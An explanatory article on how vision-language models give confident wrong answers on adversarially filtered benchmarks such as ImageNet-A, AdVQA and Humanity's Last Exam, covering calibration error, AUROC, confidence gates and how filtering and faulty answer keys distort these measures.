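# Confident wrong answers on adversarially filtered visual questions

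## Visual questions, confidence, and two ways confidence can fail

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text and answers in text. The best ones answer most everyday questions about pictures correctly but still miss some that look trivial. One published question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several providers have got it wrong. The test has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, which grew out of questions that at least one model in a panel had missed. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Failures of visual perception made up 73% of the remaining wrong answers.

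Suppose a model wrongly answers 3 to the mug question with 95% confidence. A person who sees that score will probably not count the mugs again, and software that accepts any answer above 90% will pass the 3 along. This is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with a confidence score high enough that a user or system would accept it. At 40% confidence, the same wrong count would probably do little harm. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because they see a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as only a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

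Confidence here means an estimate of the probability that an answer is right, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. It can come from what the model says when a user asks how sure it is (stated confidence), or from the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer (token probability).

### From picture to answer

A typical vision-language model has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches, 16 pixels on a side in an example from *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Further layers update every vector using the others, so the vector for a patch of white haze can carry information about the mug underneath. Researchers call the resulting vectors visual tokens.

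Many designs shrink this set before the language model receives it. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token represents a square 56 pixels wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small network to compress every two-by-two block of visual features into one token, as *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes.

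The connector also converts the visual tokens into the kind of vector that the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the visual tokens and the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words) as a single sequence. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as ordinary next-token prediction, except that some input tokens are visual and the model produces only text.

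At each step, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the answer so far. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model selects the most probable token, adds it to the answer and repeats. For the mugs, the answer may depend on a single step where "3" has a probability of 0.7 and "4" has 0.2 (these numbers are also invented). A model that reasons at length first generates intermediate text in the same way. This basic loop has no separate step that checks the count against the picture, so we would have to measure whether the 0.7 reflects how likely the count is to be right.

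### Filtered questions and perturbed images

Test-makers collect questions like the mug question by running candidates through one or more models and keeping those that a model gets wrong. Natural questions selected this way are called adversarially filtered. The word "adversarial" can be confusing because it comes from research on something else.

In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. A small change made deliberately to alter a model's output is called an adversarial perturbation. An attacker typically searches for a change to the pixel values that stays within a small fixed bound, usually written ε, and pushes the output toward a target the attacker chose. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examines such attacks on vision-language models.

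In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) extended the term "adversarial" to unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and kept ones that an image classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. The classifier labelled a picture of a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

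Errors on perturbed images and filtered questions have different causes. The model usually gets the unaltered version of a perturbed image right, so the alteration explains the error. A filtered question uses an unaltered photograph, so the error comes from the model or, occasionally, from the question or its answer key. Filtering changes the mix of questions in the test, which affects any statistic averaged over them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, accordingly tests filtered photographs separately from images with visually confusing text.

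### Calibration

One way to judge a confidence score is to see whether its numbers come true. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right.

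No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. Evaluators therefore sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

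The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

A perfect score is zero for both ECE and RMS error, but RMS error squares the gaps, so large ones count for more. If half of a model's answers fall in bins with no gap and half in bins with a gap of 0.4, the ECE is 0.20 and the RMS error is about 0.28. Neither formula keeps the sign of the gap, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one.

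Both are also averages over a particular set of questions. If a model reports 90% confidence in every answer, the same model has a calibration error of zero on a set where it gets 90% right and 0.5 on a set where it gets 40% right.

### Error ranking

Another way to judge the score ignores the size of the numbers and looks at their order. Error ranking, which researchers measure by a statistic called AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. For $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, with confidences $c$,

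$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to carry the higher scores.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes how to draw the curve: for each possible confidence threshold, plot the share of right answers that reach it against the share of wrong answers that reach it. The area under the curve measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across all thresholds.

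Earlier work gives reason to expect a value above 0.5. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that classifiers tend to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and proposed using this difference to detect errors.

AUROC needs a fair number of both right and wrong answers, though. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, 100 clear photographs of food, each with four possible labels. The AUROC was 0.92 for token probability and 0.49 for stated confidence. But the model got 99 of the 100 right, so each figure shows only where the one wrong answer ranked in confidence among the 99 right ones.

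### Ten answers

Calibration and ranking are independent. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and nine are right. Its calibration is perfect, but the wrong answer ties in confidence with each of the nine right ones, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Now let the nine right answers carry 55% and the wrong one 45%. Every right answer outranks the wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Calibration is poor: everything at 55% is right and everything at 45% is wrong, which puts each group 45 points off and makes both the ECE and the RMS error 0.45. (An evaluator who put all ten answers in one wide bin would compare a mean confidence of 54% with an accuracy of 90% and report 0.36. Binned estimates are sensitive in this way.)

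Poor calibration is the easier of the two failures to fix. If this model's answers at 55% confidence are all right and those at 45% are all wrong, relabelling them as 100% and 0% makes the calibration perfect without changing their order. Relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when all ten have 90% confidence, because any rule that changes the confidence of the wrong answer also changes the confidence of the right ones.

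Real models come fairly close to both extremes. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), Ferdous ran Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs again, both clean and degraded by blur, glare, poor light and other problems. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56. Token probability on the same answers had a higher ECE of 0.053 but an AUROC of 0.95. Someone choosing between the two scores by calibration error would have picked stated confidence, which barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in several open-weight language models. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE because the values tended to be very high or very low.

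### What a gate needs and what a reader needs

A confidence gate is a rule that accepts answers above a confidence threshold and defers the rest, often to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions whose answers it accepts. Guo and colleagues mention a medical version, in which doctors take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

A gate works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. If nine of ten answers are right and all ten have 90% confidence, the gate can only accept them all, including the error, or defer them all. If the right answers have 55% confidence and the wrong one has 45%, a threshold of 50% accepts the nine right answers and defers the error, even though the percentages don't match the accuracy.

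When a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones only moderately well, filtering out errors by confidence also discards many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, within the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published results on factual text questions. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at about 0.95 and above.

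The threshold also has to work across different sets of questions. Suppose a model gives right answers 95% confidence and wrong ones 70% on easy photographs, and an operator sets the threshold at 85%. On harder photographs, the model gives right answers 98% and wrong ones 90%. The AUROC is 1 on both sets, but the gate accepts every error on the harder one. A threshold of 93% would have stopped those errors, but the operator could not have known that from the easy photographs.

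Ferdous measured something similar by setting a threshold at which the gate accepted 90% of clean photographs, then keeping it fixed as the images got worse. With a 7-billion-parameter model, coverage fell to 44% under the strongest glare, and the gate accepted no wrong answers. With a 2-billion-parameter model at the same reduced numerical precision, coverage fell only to 65%, and the gate accepted wrong answers on 12% of all the photographs, up from 2% on clean ones. Each condition had only 100 photographs, but the difference between the two models is still hard to attribute to chance.

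A person who reads a percentage beside a single answer needs the model to be calibrated. Say a wrong count costs $100 and a recount costs $4. If the answer has a 95% chance of being right, trusting it costs $5 on average, so the recount is worth it. At 97%, trusting it costs $3 on average, so it isn't. This calculation only works if about 95 of 100 answers marked 95% are right. If a model ranked its answers perfectly but gave every right answer 55% confidence, this person would recount every time.

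Calibration and ranking both depend on the questions as well as the model, and a filter that selects for failure changes the questions drastically. The candle example, at 99.94% confidence, would pass almost any confidence threshold, but one photograph cannot show whether confidence still helps identify errors across a whole test of questions chosen because models fail them.

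## How questions are filtered against models

A filtered test needs proposed questions, a filter panel (the models whose failures decide which questions stay in), a rule for what counts as a failure, and a way to check that the expected answer is right. Procedures differ a lot on all of these. Hendrycks and colleagues threw out a photograph if a classifier recognised it even once, whereas Kelly and colleagues accepted a question for Humanity's First Exam after a single error in 20 runs.

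### Swapping easy options for harder ones

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a procedure called adversarial filtering to fix a problem with multiple-choice questions about text. People who write wrong options leave traces of style, such as favourite words or a typical length, and a model can learn to spot the right option from these traces without understanding the question.

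SWAG questions give the start of a video caption and ask what happens next. If a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, the right ending has her setting her fingers on the keys. The right endings came from real captions. A language model wrote the wrong ones, 1,023 for each caption, and a loop cut these down to nine:

1. Start each caption with a small set of machine-written endings.
2. Split the captions at random and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
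3. On the other 20%, find the wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. These are the easy ones.
4. For each caption, replace two easy endings with unused ones that the classifier scores higher.
5. Split the captions again and repeat until the process settles.

The classifier combined four simple models that looked at surface features such as length and common words. Over the rounds, its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then saw each real ending among five machine-written ones, marked every ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. A question normally entered the dataset if the worker ranked the real ending first or second. For most of the dataset, only one worker checked each question. People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, while the best models of the time got under 60%.

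The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) notes that SWAG was "solved" soon after the language model BERT appeared. The filtering loop had removed clues that four simple classifiers could use, but a stronger model could still find others.

### Photographs that fail every time

Hendrycks and colleagues brought filtering to photographs in 2019 with ImageNet-A, using a much stricter rule. They chose 200 categories in which a mix-up would be a glaring mistake, such as a cat taken for a candle. They then ran two versions of the ResNet-50 classifier on ten different crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly. They also discarded near misses, where either version gave the correct category more than 15% confidence.

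Of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs downloaded, 8,925 remained after filtering with the two classifiers. Some mistakes were far more common than others, so each particular confusion was limited to 15 images, which left 1,452. Graduate students who had memorised the categories then picked 80 clear pictures by hand, about one in a thousand of the originals.

The full set has 7,500 photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students could label about 90% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, labeled about 2% correctly, so other classifiers share some of ResNet-50's weaknesses.

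Hendrycks and colleagues filtered a companion set, ImageNet-O, by confidence. Its 2,000 images show things outside the classifier's categories, so any label it gives is wrong. They kept images that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. Because the images were selected for ResNet-50's confident errors, counting those errors on ImageNet-O doesn't measure how often the classifier makes them elsewhere. The 15% rule for ImageNet-A is a milder version of this filter. It guarantees that wrong categories share at least 85% of the probability, though no single one has to hold most of it.

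### People writing against a live model

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) built the AdVQA dataset, described in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, by letting people try to fool a running model. One crowd worker, shown a photograph of a cat in a tie, asked how many cartoon drawings were on the tie. The answer is 4, but three models that had not taken part in the filtering answered 1, 1 and 2.

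Workers saw an everyday photograph and typed a question about it. The model, which had won the main visual question answering contest of 2020, answered immediately, and the worker judged whether the answer was wrong. A worker could stop after getting one wrong answer or after at least ten tries, and could skip a difficult image after three failures. Workers needed an average of about five tries and just under four minutes to find a question the model answered incorrectly.

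Two other workers then judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, with a third to break ties. A valid question needed the image and could be answered from it. The original workers claimed that the model had answered 33,074 of 75,669 questions wrongly. The checkers confirmed 28,522 of these claims and rejected about one in seven. Ten people then independently answered each remaining question, and they could answer "unanswerable".

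(Li, Lei and colleagues published a separate dataset in the same year under the name Adversarial VQA. They also had people write questions against live models, in several rounds.)

### Expert questions that stump a whole panel

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship to attract specialists, who submitted difficult academic questions with short answers that a program could mark.

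A panel of models answered each question before any reviewer saw it. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions went to those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, but multiple-choice questions could still pass if one model was right, since it could have guessed.

The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the panel and went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees, and 2,500 made the final test. About 350 of these (14%) include an image. Reviewers scored the submissions against a rubric and suggested improvements, but they did not have to fully verify a worked solution if that would take more than five minutes. As a result, the question's author is often the only person who has checked the answer to a research-level chemistry question.

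Most of this test has little to do with objects such as mugs and candles, but it is relevant here because it has produced some of the best-known figures on overconfident models.

### One error in twenty runs

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts that showed leading models failing at simple tasks. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the prompts into 23 single skills, such as counting objects or naming colours. They then wrote new questions for each skill so that models would not already have seen them.

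The panel in May and June 2026 had five models: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Flash-Lite from Google. Each model tried a question four times. A question passed if any model answered it wrong even once.

Reviewers also applied three yes-or-no criteria. The task and the failure had to be easy to explain (simplicity), an ordinary person had to be able to solve the task with common sense or perception (relatability), and a failure by a leading model had to look absurd (shock value). Filtering by all the rules left 321 seed questions. The published test has 136 families of four closely related prompts, with each family built from one seed. It can therefore show whether a model that counts correctly in one prompt also does so in a near copy.

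The shock-value test is an unusual filter because it selects errors by how shocking people find them. A miscount of 40 overlapping mugs would probably not pass. The test should therefore favour mistakes that users don't expect and so are less likely to check for.

### Unlucky runs

Models often pick each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most probable one. The same model can then answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a filter that tries each question once will keep some that the model usually gets right.

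Suppose a test-maker tries 1,000 questions once each on one model, which has a 90% chance of answering each of 800 easy questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the 200 hard ones. The filter keeps only the questions the model gets wrong, which are about 80 of the easy ones and 180 of the hard ones, so nearly a third of the new test is easy for this model. If the same model is run again on those questions, it scores about 35% without having improved. If the filter required two failures, it would keep about 8 easy questions and 162 hard ones, and the model would score about 14% on a rerun.

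Phan and colleagues saw a version of this on the finished exam, where models scored above zero even though the questions were chosen to stump them. They attributed these scores to noise in the models' answers and chose not to filter harder. They also warned that small changes in accuracy near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Their panel rule already limited the effect of this noise, because several models had to fail on the same question. If four models each have an even chance of answering an exact-answer question correctly, and their errors are independent, all four fail only about 6% of the time.

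The rule for Humanity's First Exam has the opposite effect. If all five models get a question right on 95% of runs, again independently, the chance of at least one error in 20 runs is 64%. If they get it right on 99% of runs, the chance is still 18%. This suits a reliability test meant to catch rare failures. But a question can enter the test without being hard for any model in the usual sense, and a model may be right to report high confidence on it.

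### The filtering model's disadvantage

Filtering also selects questions that are hard mainly for the models used to filter them. The live model used to build AdVQA scored 10% on the finished test. When Sheng and colleagues retrained the same architecture from a different random starting point, it scored 27%, about the same as most of the other models they tried. On ordinary questions, the two versions scored similarly, at 74% and 71%.

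The retrained copy lost about 45 points from ordinary questions to filtered ones, and the original lost about 18 more. Most of the difficulty seems to be common to models of that period, and the rest specific to one set of trained weights. Sheng and colleagues note that the gap between the two may also exist because they used AdVQA's validation questions to select the best version of every other model but could not do so for the live one.

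Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect more systematically, though only on text. They took four existing datasets and filtered each one separately with 18 models. Their algorithm trains many weak classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions these classifiers mostly get right, and repeats. They then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

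When a model was tested on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom, and no model rose. Rankings also became unstable as the filtering model got stronger. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, on a task where guessing gets about a third right. The scores were then so close together that a few questions could change the models' order.

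Phang and colleagues recommend against using the filtering model to measure how hard a filtered test is. The same caution applies to measuring that model's calibration error, because calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. A model from the filtering panel will tend to look more overconfident than an equally good model outside it.

### Ambiguous questions

Two of the datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered had labels from five annotators per question. The stronger the filtering model, the less the annotators agreed on the remaining questions. Agreement was high throughout on the questions that the algorithm removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the contested questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy against a single majority label cannot separate these cases either.

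If a question has two defensible answers and the answer key lists only one, a good model may well give the other, and the filter records a failure. Sheng and colleagues give "What is the person doing?" as an example of an invalid question when the image shows several people doing different things. Even the mug question in Humanity's First Exam depends on where the "forefront" of the picture ends. Most people will draw that line in the same place, but a model that draws it elsewhere could count the mugs in front of its line correctly and still be marked wrong.

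Filtering doesn't have to leave a test full of contested questions. People agreed more on AdVQA's filtered questions than on ordinary ones, with human performance against the collected answers at 91% compared with 81%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that workers may have written more specific questions because they had to decide whether the model was wrong, although differences in procedure or chance could also explain the gap. People checked AdVQA's questions in several rounds after the model failed on them. Phang and colleagues applied their algorithm without any new human check, which may be why their filtered set had so many contested questions.

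AdVQA still contains some ambiguous questions. Its scoring gives credit for an answer that matches some of the ten people who answered the question. On a sample of questions where all ten agreed, the live model scored only about 0.1%, so nearly all of its 10% on the full test must have come from questions where people gave different answers. In those cases, the filtering had counted the model's answer as wrong even though some people gave the same one.

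### Wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key is even more likely to pass the filter. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. The panel misses 95 (10%) of the 950 questions with correct keys, and its answers don't match any of the 50 wrong keys. The filtered set then has 145 questions, and about a third of them have wrong keys, up from 5% of the submissions. A stronger panel makes this problem worse unless people check the answers afterwards. If the panel missed only 5% of the questions with correct keys, more than half of the filtered set would have wrong keys.

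Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using a literature-search agent and independent experts. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* links the errors to expert reviews that lasted only a few minutes per question.

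The audit covered about an eighth of the exam and no images, and an answer that contradicts a published paper is not always wrong. But the exam had already been cleaned up once. By April 2025, its makers had removed the errors that the public correctly reported through a bug bounty, along with questions that models could easily answer by searching the web, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*.

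Phan and colleagues audited the public questions themselves and estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time. In response to FutureHouse's criticism, a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement of about 18%. Phan and colleagues argued that such rates are normal for expert-level tests and planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. The 18% and 30% figures do not directly conflict, because the first measures expert disagreement and the second measures contradiction by the literature. Even 15% would be a serious problem for anyone studying confident errors, because a capable model's answers to those questions may be right and still be marked wrong.

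Several cleaned versions now exist. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted chemistry and biology questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced the most detailed revision, *HLE-Verified*. They reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final expert decision. They accepted 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The defects included notation mistakes and gaps in the worked solutions, and many uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers lacked, so these numbers do not mean that three quarters of the answer keys were wrong.

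Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the original and the revised questions. Average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or key was wrong. Some of that gain may come from clearer wording that made questions easier, but its size suggests that a good share of the answers marked wrong on the faulty questions were not the models' mistakes. A newer refined version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index.

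Wrong answer keys distort confidence figures as well as accuracy. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give 100 answers at 90% confidence and get 90 right. If 20 of the questions have wrong keys and the model is right on 18 of these, its measured accuracy drops to 72%, and the evaluator would wrongly report an 18-point calibration gap. The 18 right answers would also be counted as confident errors, and changing the model's confidence could remove them only by making it less confident in correct answers.

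Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the question or its key. Confidence is therefore useful for finding bad questions. When several models confidently give the same answer and the key lists another, a person should check the key before counting the answers as confident errors. This takes a few seconds for a photograph of mugs, but for a research question in biochemistry it can take an expert much longer than the five minutes the original reviewers had.

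## How confident the wrong answers are, and how much the filter explains

The best-known confidence figures for filtered questions come from Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues told every model to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in that order. The score is therefore the model's stated confidence, written after the explanation and answer. OpenAI's o3-mini model then judged each reply by comparing the answer with the key, allowing for small numerical differences, and copied out the confidence score.

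The judge had instructions to record 100% confidence if a reply had no score. A reply that broke off before the last line would therefore count as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. The effect on mean confidence depends on how often this happened. For example, a model that left out the score on one answer in ten and wrote 50% on all the others would have a mean confidence of 55%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

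In early 2025, every model did badly on accuracy and calibration. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with an RMS calibration error of 89%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 4.1% right with an error of 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 4.6% right with an error of 88%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, got 8.0% right with an error of 83%. Phan and colleagues took the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination, arguing that models with such low accuracy should recognise their uncertainty.

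The errors have since come down. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), adds three models released after the exam. Claude 4 Sonnet got 7.8% right with an error of 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% with 72%, and GPT-5 25.3% with 50%. Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, listed 55 entries on the exam's online leaderboard in late 2026. The top entry got 54.8% right with an error of 39%, and the second got 46.5% right with an error of 20%. No other entry had an error below 34%.

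Several well-known models score a little lower. In May 2026, Scale AI reported scores of 46.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (with an error of 51%), 44.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (error 38%), and 36.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (error 47%).

All of these figures pool text questions with image questions, and only about 14% of the exam has images. Phan and colleagues also gave results for the text questions alone, and for the six early models that could take images, the text-only error was within two points of the pooled one. We can infer very little about the image questions from this, because even a large difference would hardly change the pooled figure. If a model had an error of 83% on text and 93% on images, its pooled error would be about 84.5%. The *Nature* version reports accuracy separately for image questions, but not calibration.

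The exam's images are also unusual. One published question shows a chemical reaction and asks for the types of its steps, and another shows a Roman tombstone inscription and asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script. A model can identify everything in such an image and still fail at the chemistry or the translation. The exam is therefore good evidence of how models state confidence on filtered questions in general, but weak evidence of how they state it when they make perceptual errors, such as miscounting mugs.

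### Working out the confidence from the error

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so its fall from 89% to 39% doesn't by itself show that models became less confident. Accuracy rose from 2.7% to 54.8% over the same period. Mean confidence can be estimated from the published calibration error and accuracy.

Write $A$ for accuracy, $C$ for mean confidence and $E$ for the RMS error, all as fractions. In each bin of answers, take the gap between confidence and accuracy, keeping its sign. The average of these gaps, weighted by bin size, is exactly $C - A$. The average of a set of numbers is never larger than their root mean square, so $C - A \le E$, and therefore

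$$C \le A + E.$$

For GPT-4o this gives 2.7% + 89%, or about 92%. The upper bound holds for any model. It is close to the true value when the model is overconfident by a similar amount in every bin, and further above it when that amount varies a lot.

A lower bound needs one assumption, which is that the model is overconfident throughout, with no bin where accuracy exceeds confidence. Every gap then lies between 0 and 1, and squaring such a number can only make it smaller. So the average squared gap, $E^2$, cannot exceed the average gap, and

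$$A + E^2 \le C \le A + E.$$

GPT-4o's mean confidence on the exam was then somewhere between 82% and 92%. The table applies the same calculation to other models.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 82–92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 77–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 73–94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 50–75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 58–83% |
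| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 59–82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 72–97% |
| Second entry, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 50–67% |
| Top entry, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 70–94% |

The top entry's range contains all of GPT-4o's, so its stated confidence may well be the same as GPT-4o's, with its lower error due entirely to answering more questions correctly. For example, a model that gave 92% confidence for every answer would have an error of about 89% at GPT-4o's accuracy and about 37% at the top entry's.

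The low end of the top entry's range, a mean of 70%, is possible but odd, because it would require about 15% of the answers to be wrong at 100% confidence and the rest to be perfectly calibrated. The true figure is probably nearer the high end.

The second entry's average confidence is at most about 67%, well below the lowest GPT-4o could have averaged, so that model does report lower confidence. Earlier models did too. When Scale AI updated the leaderboard in August 2025, one entry had 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%, and another had 19.2% and 39%, so their average confidence was at most about 54% and 58%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the same list with similar accuracy and twice the error. The spread between models has therefore been wide since at least mid-2025, and the trend over time is less clear than the falling errors suggest.

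A low calibration error does not mean that the confidence scores are useful for catching errors. A model that gave 66.5% confidence for every answer and got 46.5% right would match the second entry's figures exactly, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would be 0.5, the same as chance. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so the second entry's confidence scores could separate right answers from wrong ones quite well or not at all. According to the *Nature* version, developers of the newer models have had access to the exam's questions, so some of the drop in confidence might be specific to questions of this kind.

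### A faultless model on its own mistakes

The calculation so far doesn't account for how the exam's questions were selected. They were kept because models failed them, and a filter like that produces a calibration error even for a well-calibrated model.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of them at 95% confidence and 200 at 40%. It gets 760 of the first group right and 80 of the second, so its accuracy is 84%. A test-maker now keeps only the 160 questions that it got wrong. Of these, 40 carry 95% confidence and 120 carry 40%. The mean confidence on the new test is

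$$\frac{40 \times 0.95 + 120 \times 0.40}{160} \approx 0.54.$$

Accuracy is zero, because the test-maker removed every right answer. The gap in each group is therefore just its confidence, and the RMS error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{40 \times 0.95^2 + 120 \times 0.40^2}{160}} \approx 0.59.$$

The model's calibration error was zero on the original 1,000 questions. On the finished test, its accuracy was 0% and its calibration error was 59%, so someone who saw only those results would conclude that the model was badly overconfident.

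There is a limit to how far this can go. A calibrated model's mean confidence on its own errors cannot exceed its accuracy on the whole pool. Let $P$ be the confidence on a question drawn at random from the pool, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Since the model is calibrated, $\mu$ is also its accuracy, and a question answered at confidence $P$ has a chance of $1 - P$ of being an error. Averaging confidence over the errors gives

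$$\text{mean confidence on errors} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-P]} = \frac{\mu - \mathbb{E}[P^2]}{1-\mu}.$$

The average of $P^2$ is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so this becomes

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu},$$

which is never more than $\mu$. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.84 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.0484. Dividing 0.0484 by 0.16 gives about 0.30, and 0.84 minus 0.30 is the 54% found above.

The variance term shows that the filter most inflates the error of models whose confidence varies least. A calibrated model whose confidence varies a lot between questions has already given low confidence to many of the questions it gets wrong. Suppose instead that a model gives 98% confidence on each of 1,000 easy photographs and answers 980 correctly. A test made of the 20 photographs it got wrong would show an RMS error of 98%, worse than any model on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the model is perfectly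 calibrated on the full 1,000.

This does make the model useless for spotting those 20 errors, with an AUROC of 0.5. But the filtered test can't show that, because it contains no right answers to compare the errors with.

### Whether the errors repeat

The 59% figure also depends on the model failing the same questions again. If 40% confidence means that the model gets a particular question right on 40% of its runs, then on a second run through the 160 filtered questions it would correctly answer about 38 of the 40 questions with 95% confidence and 48 of the 120 with 40% confidence. Accuracy and mean confidence would both be 54%, so there would be no calibration error.

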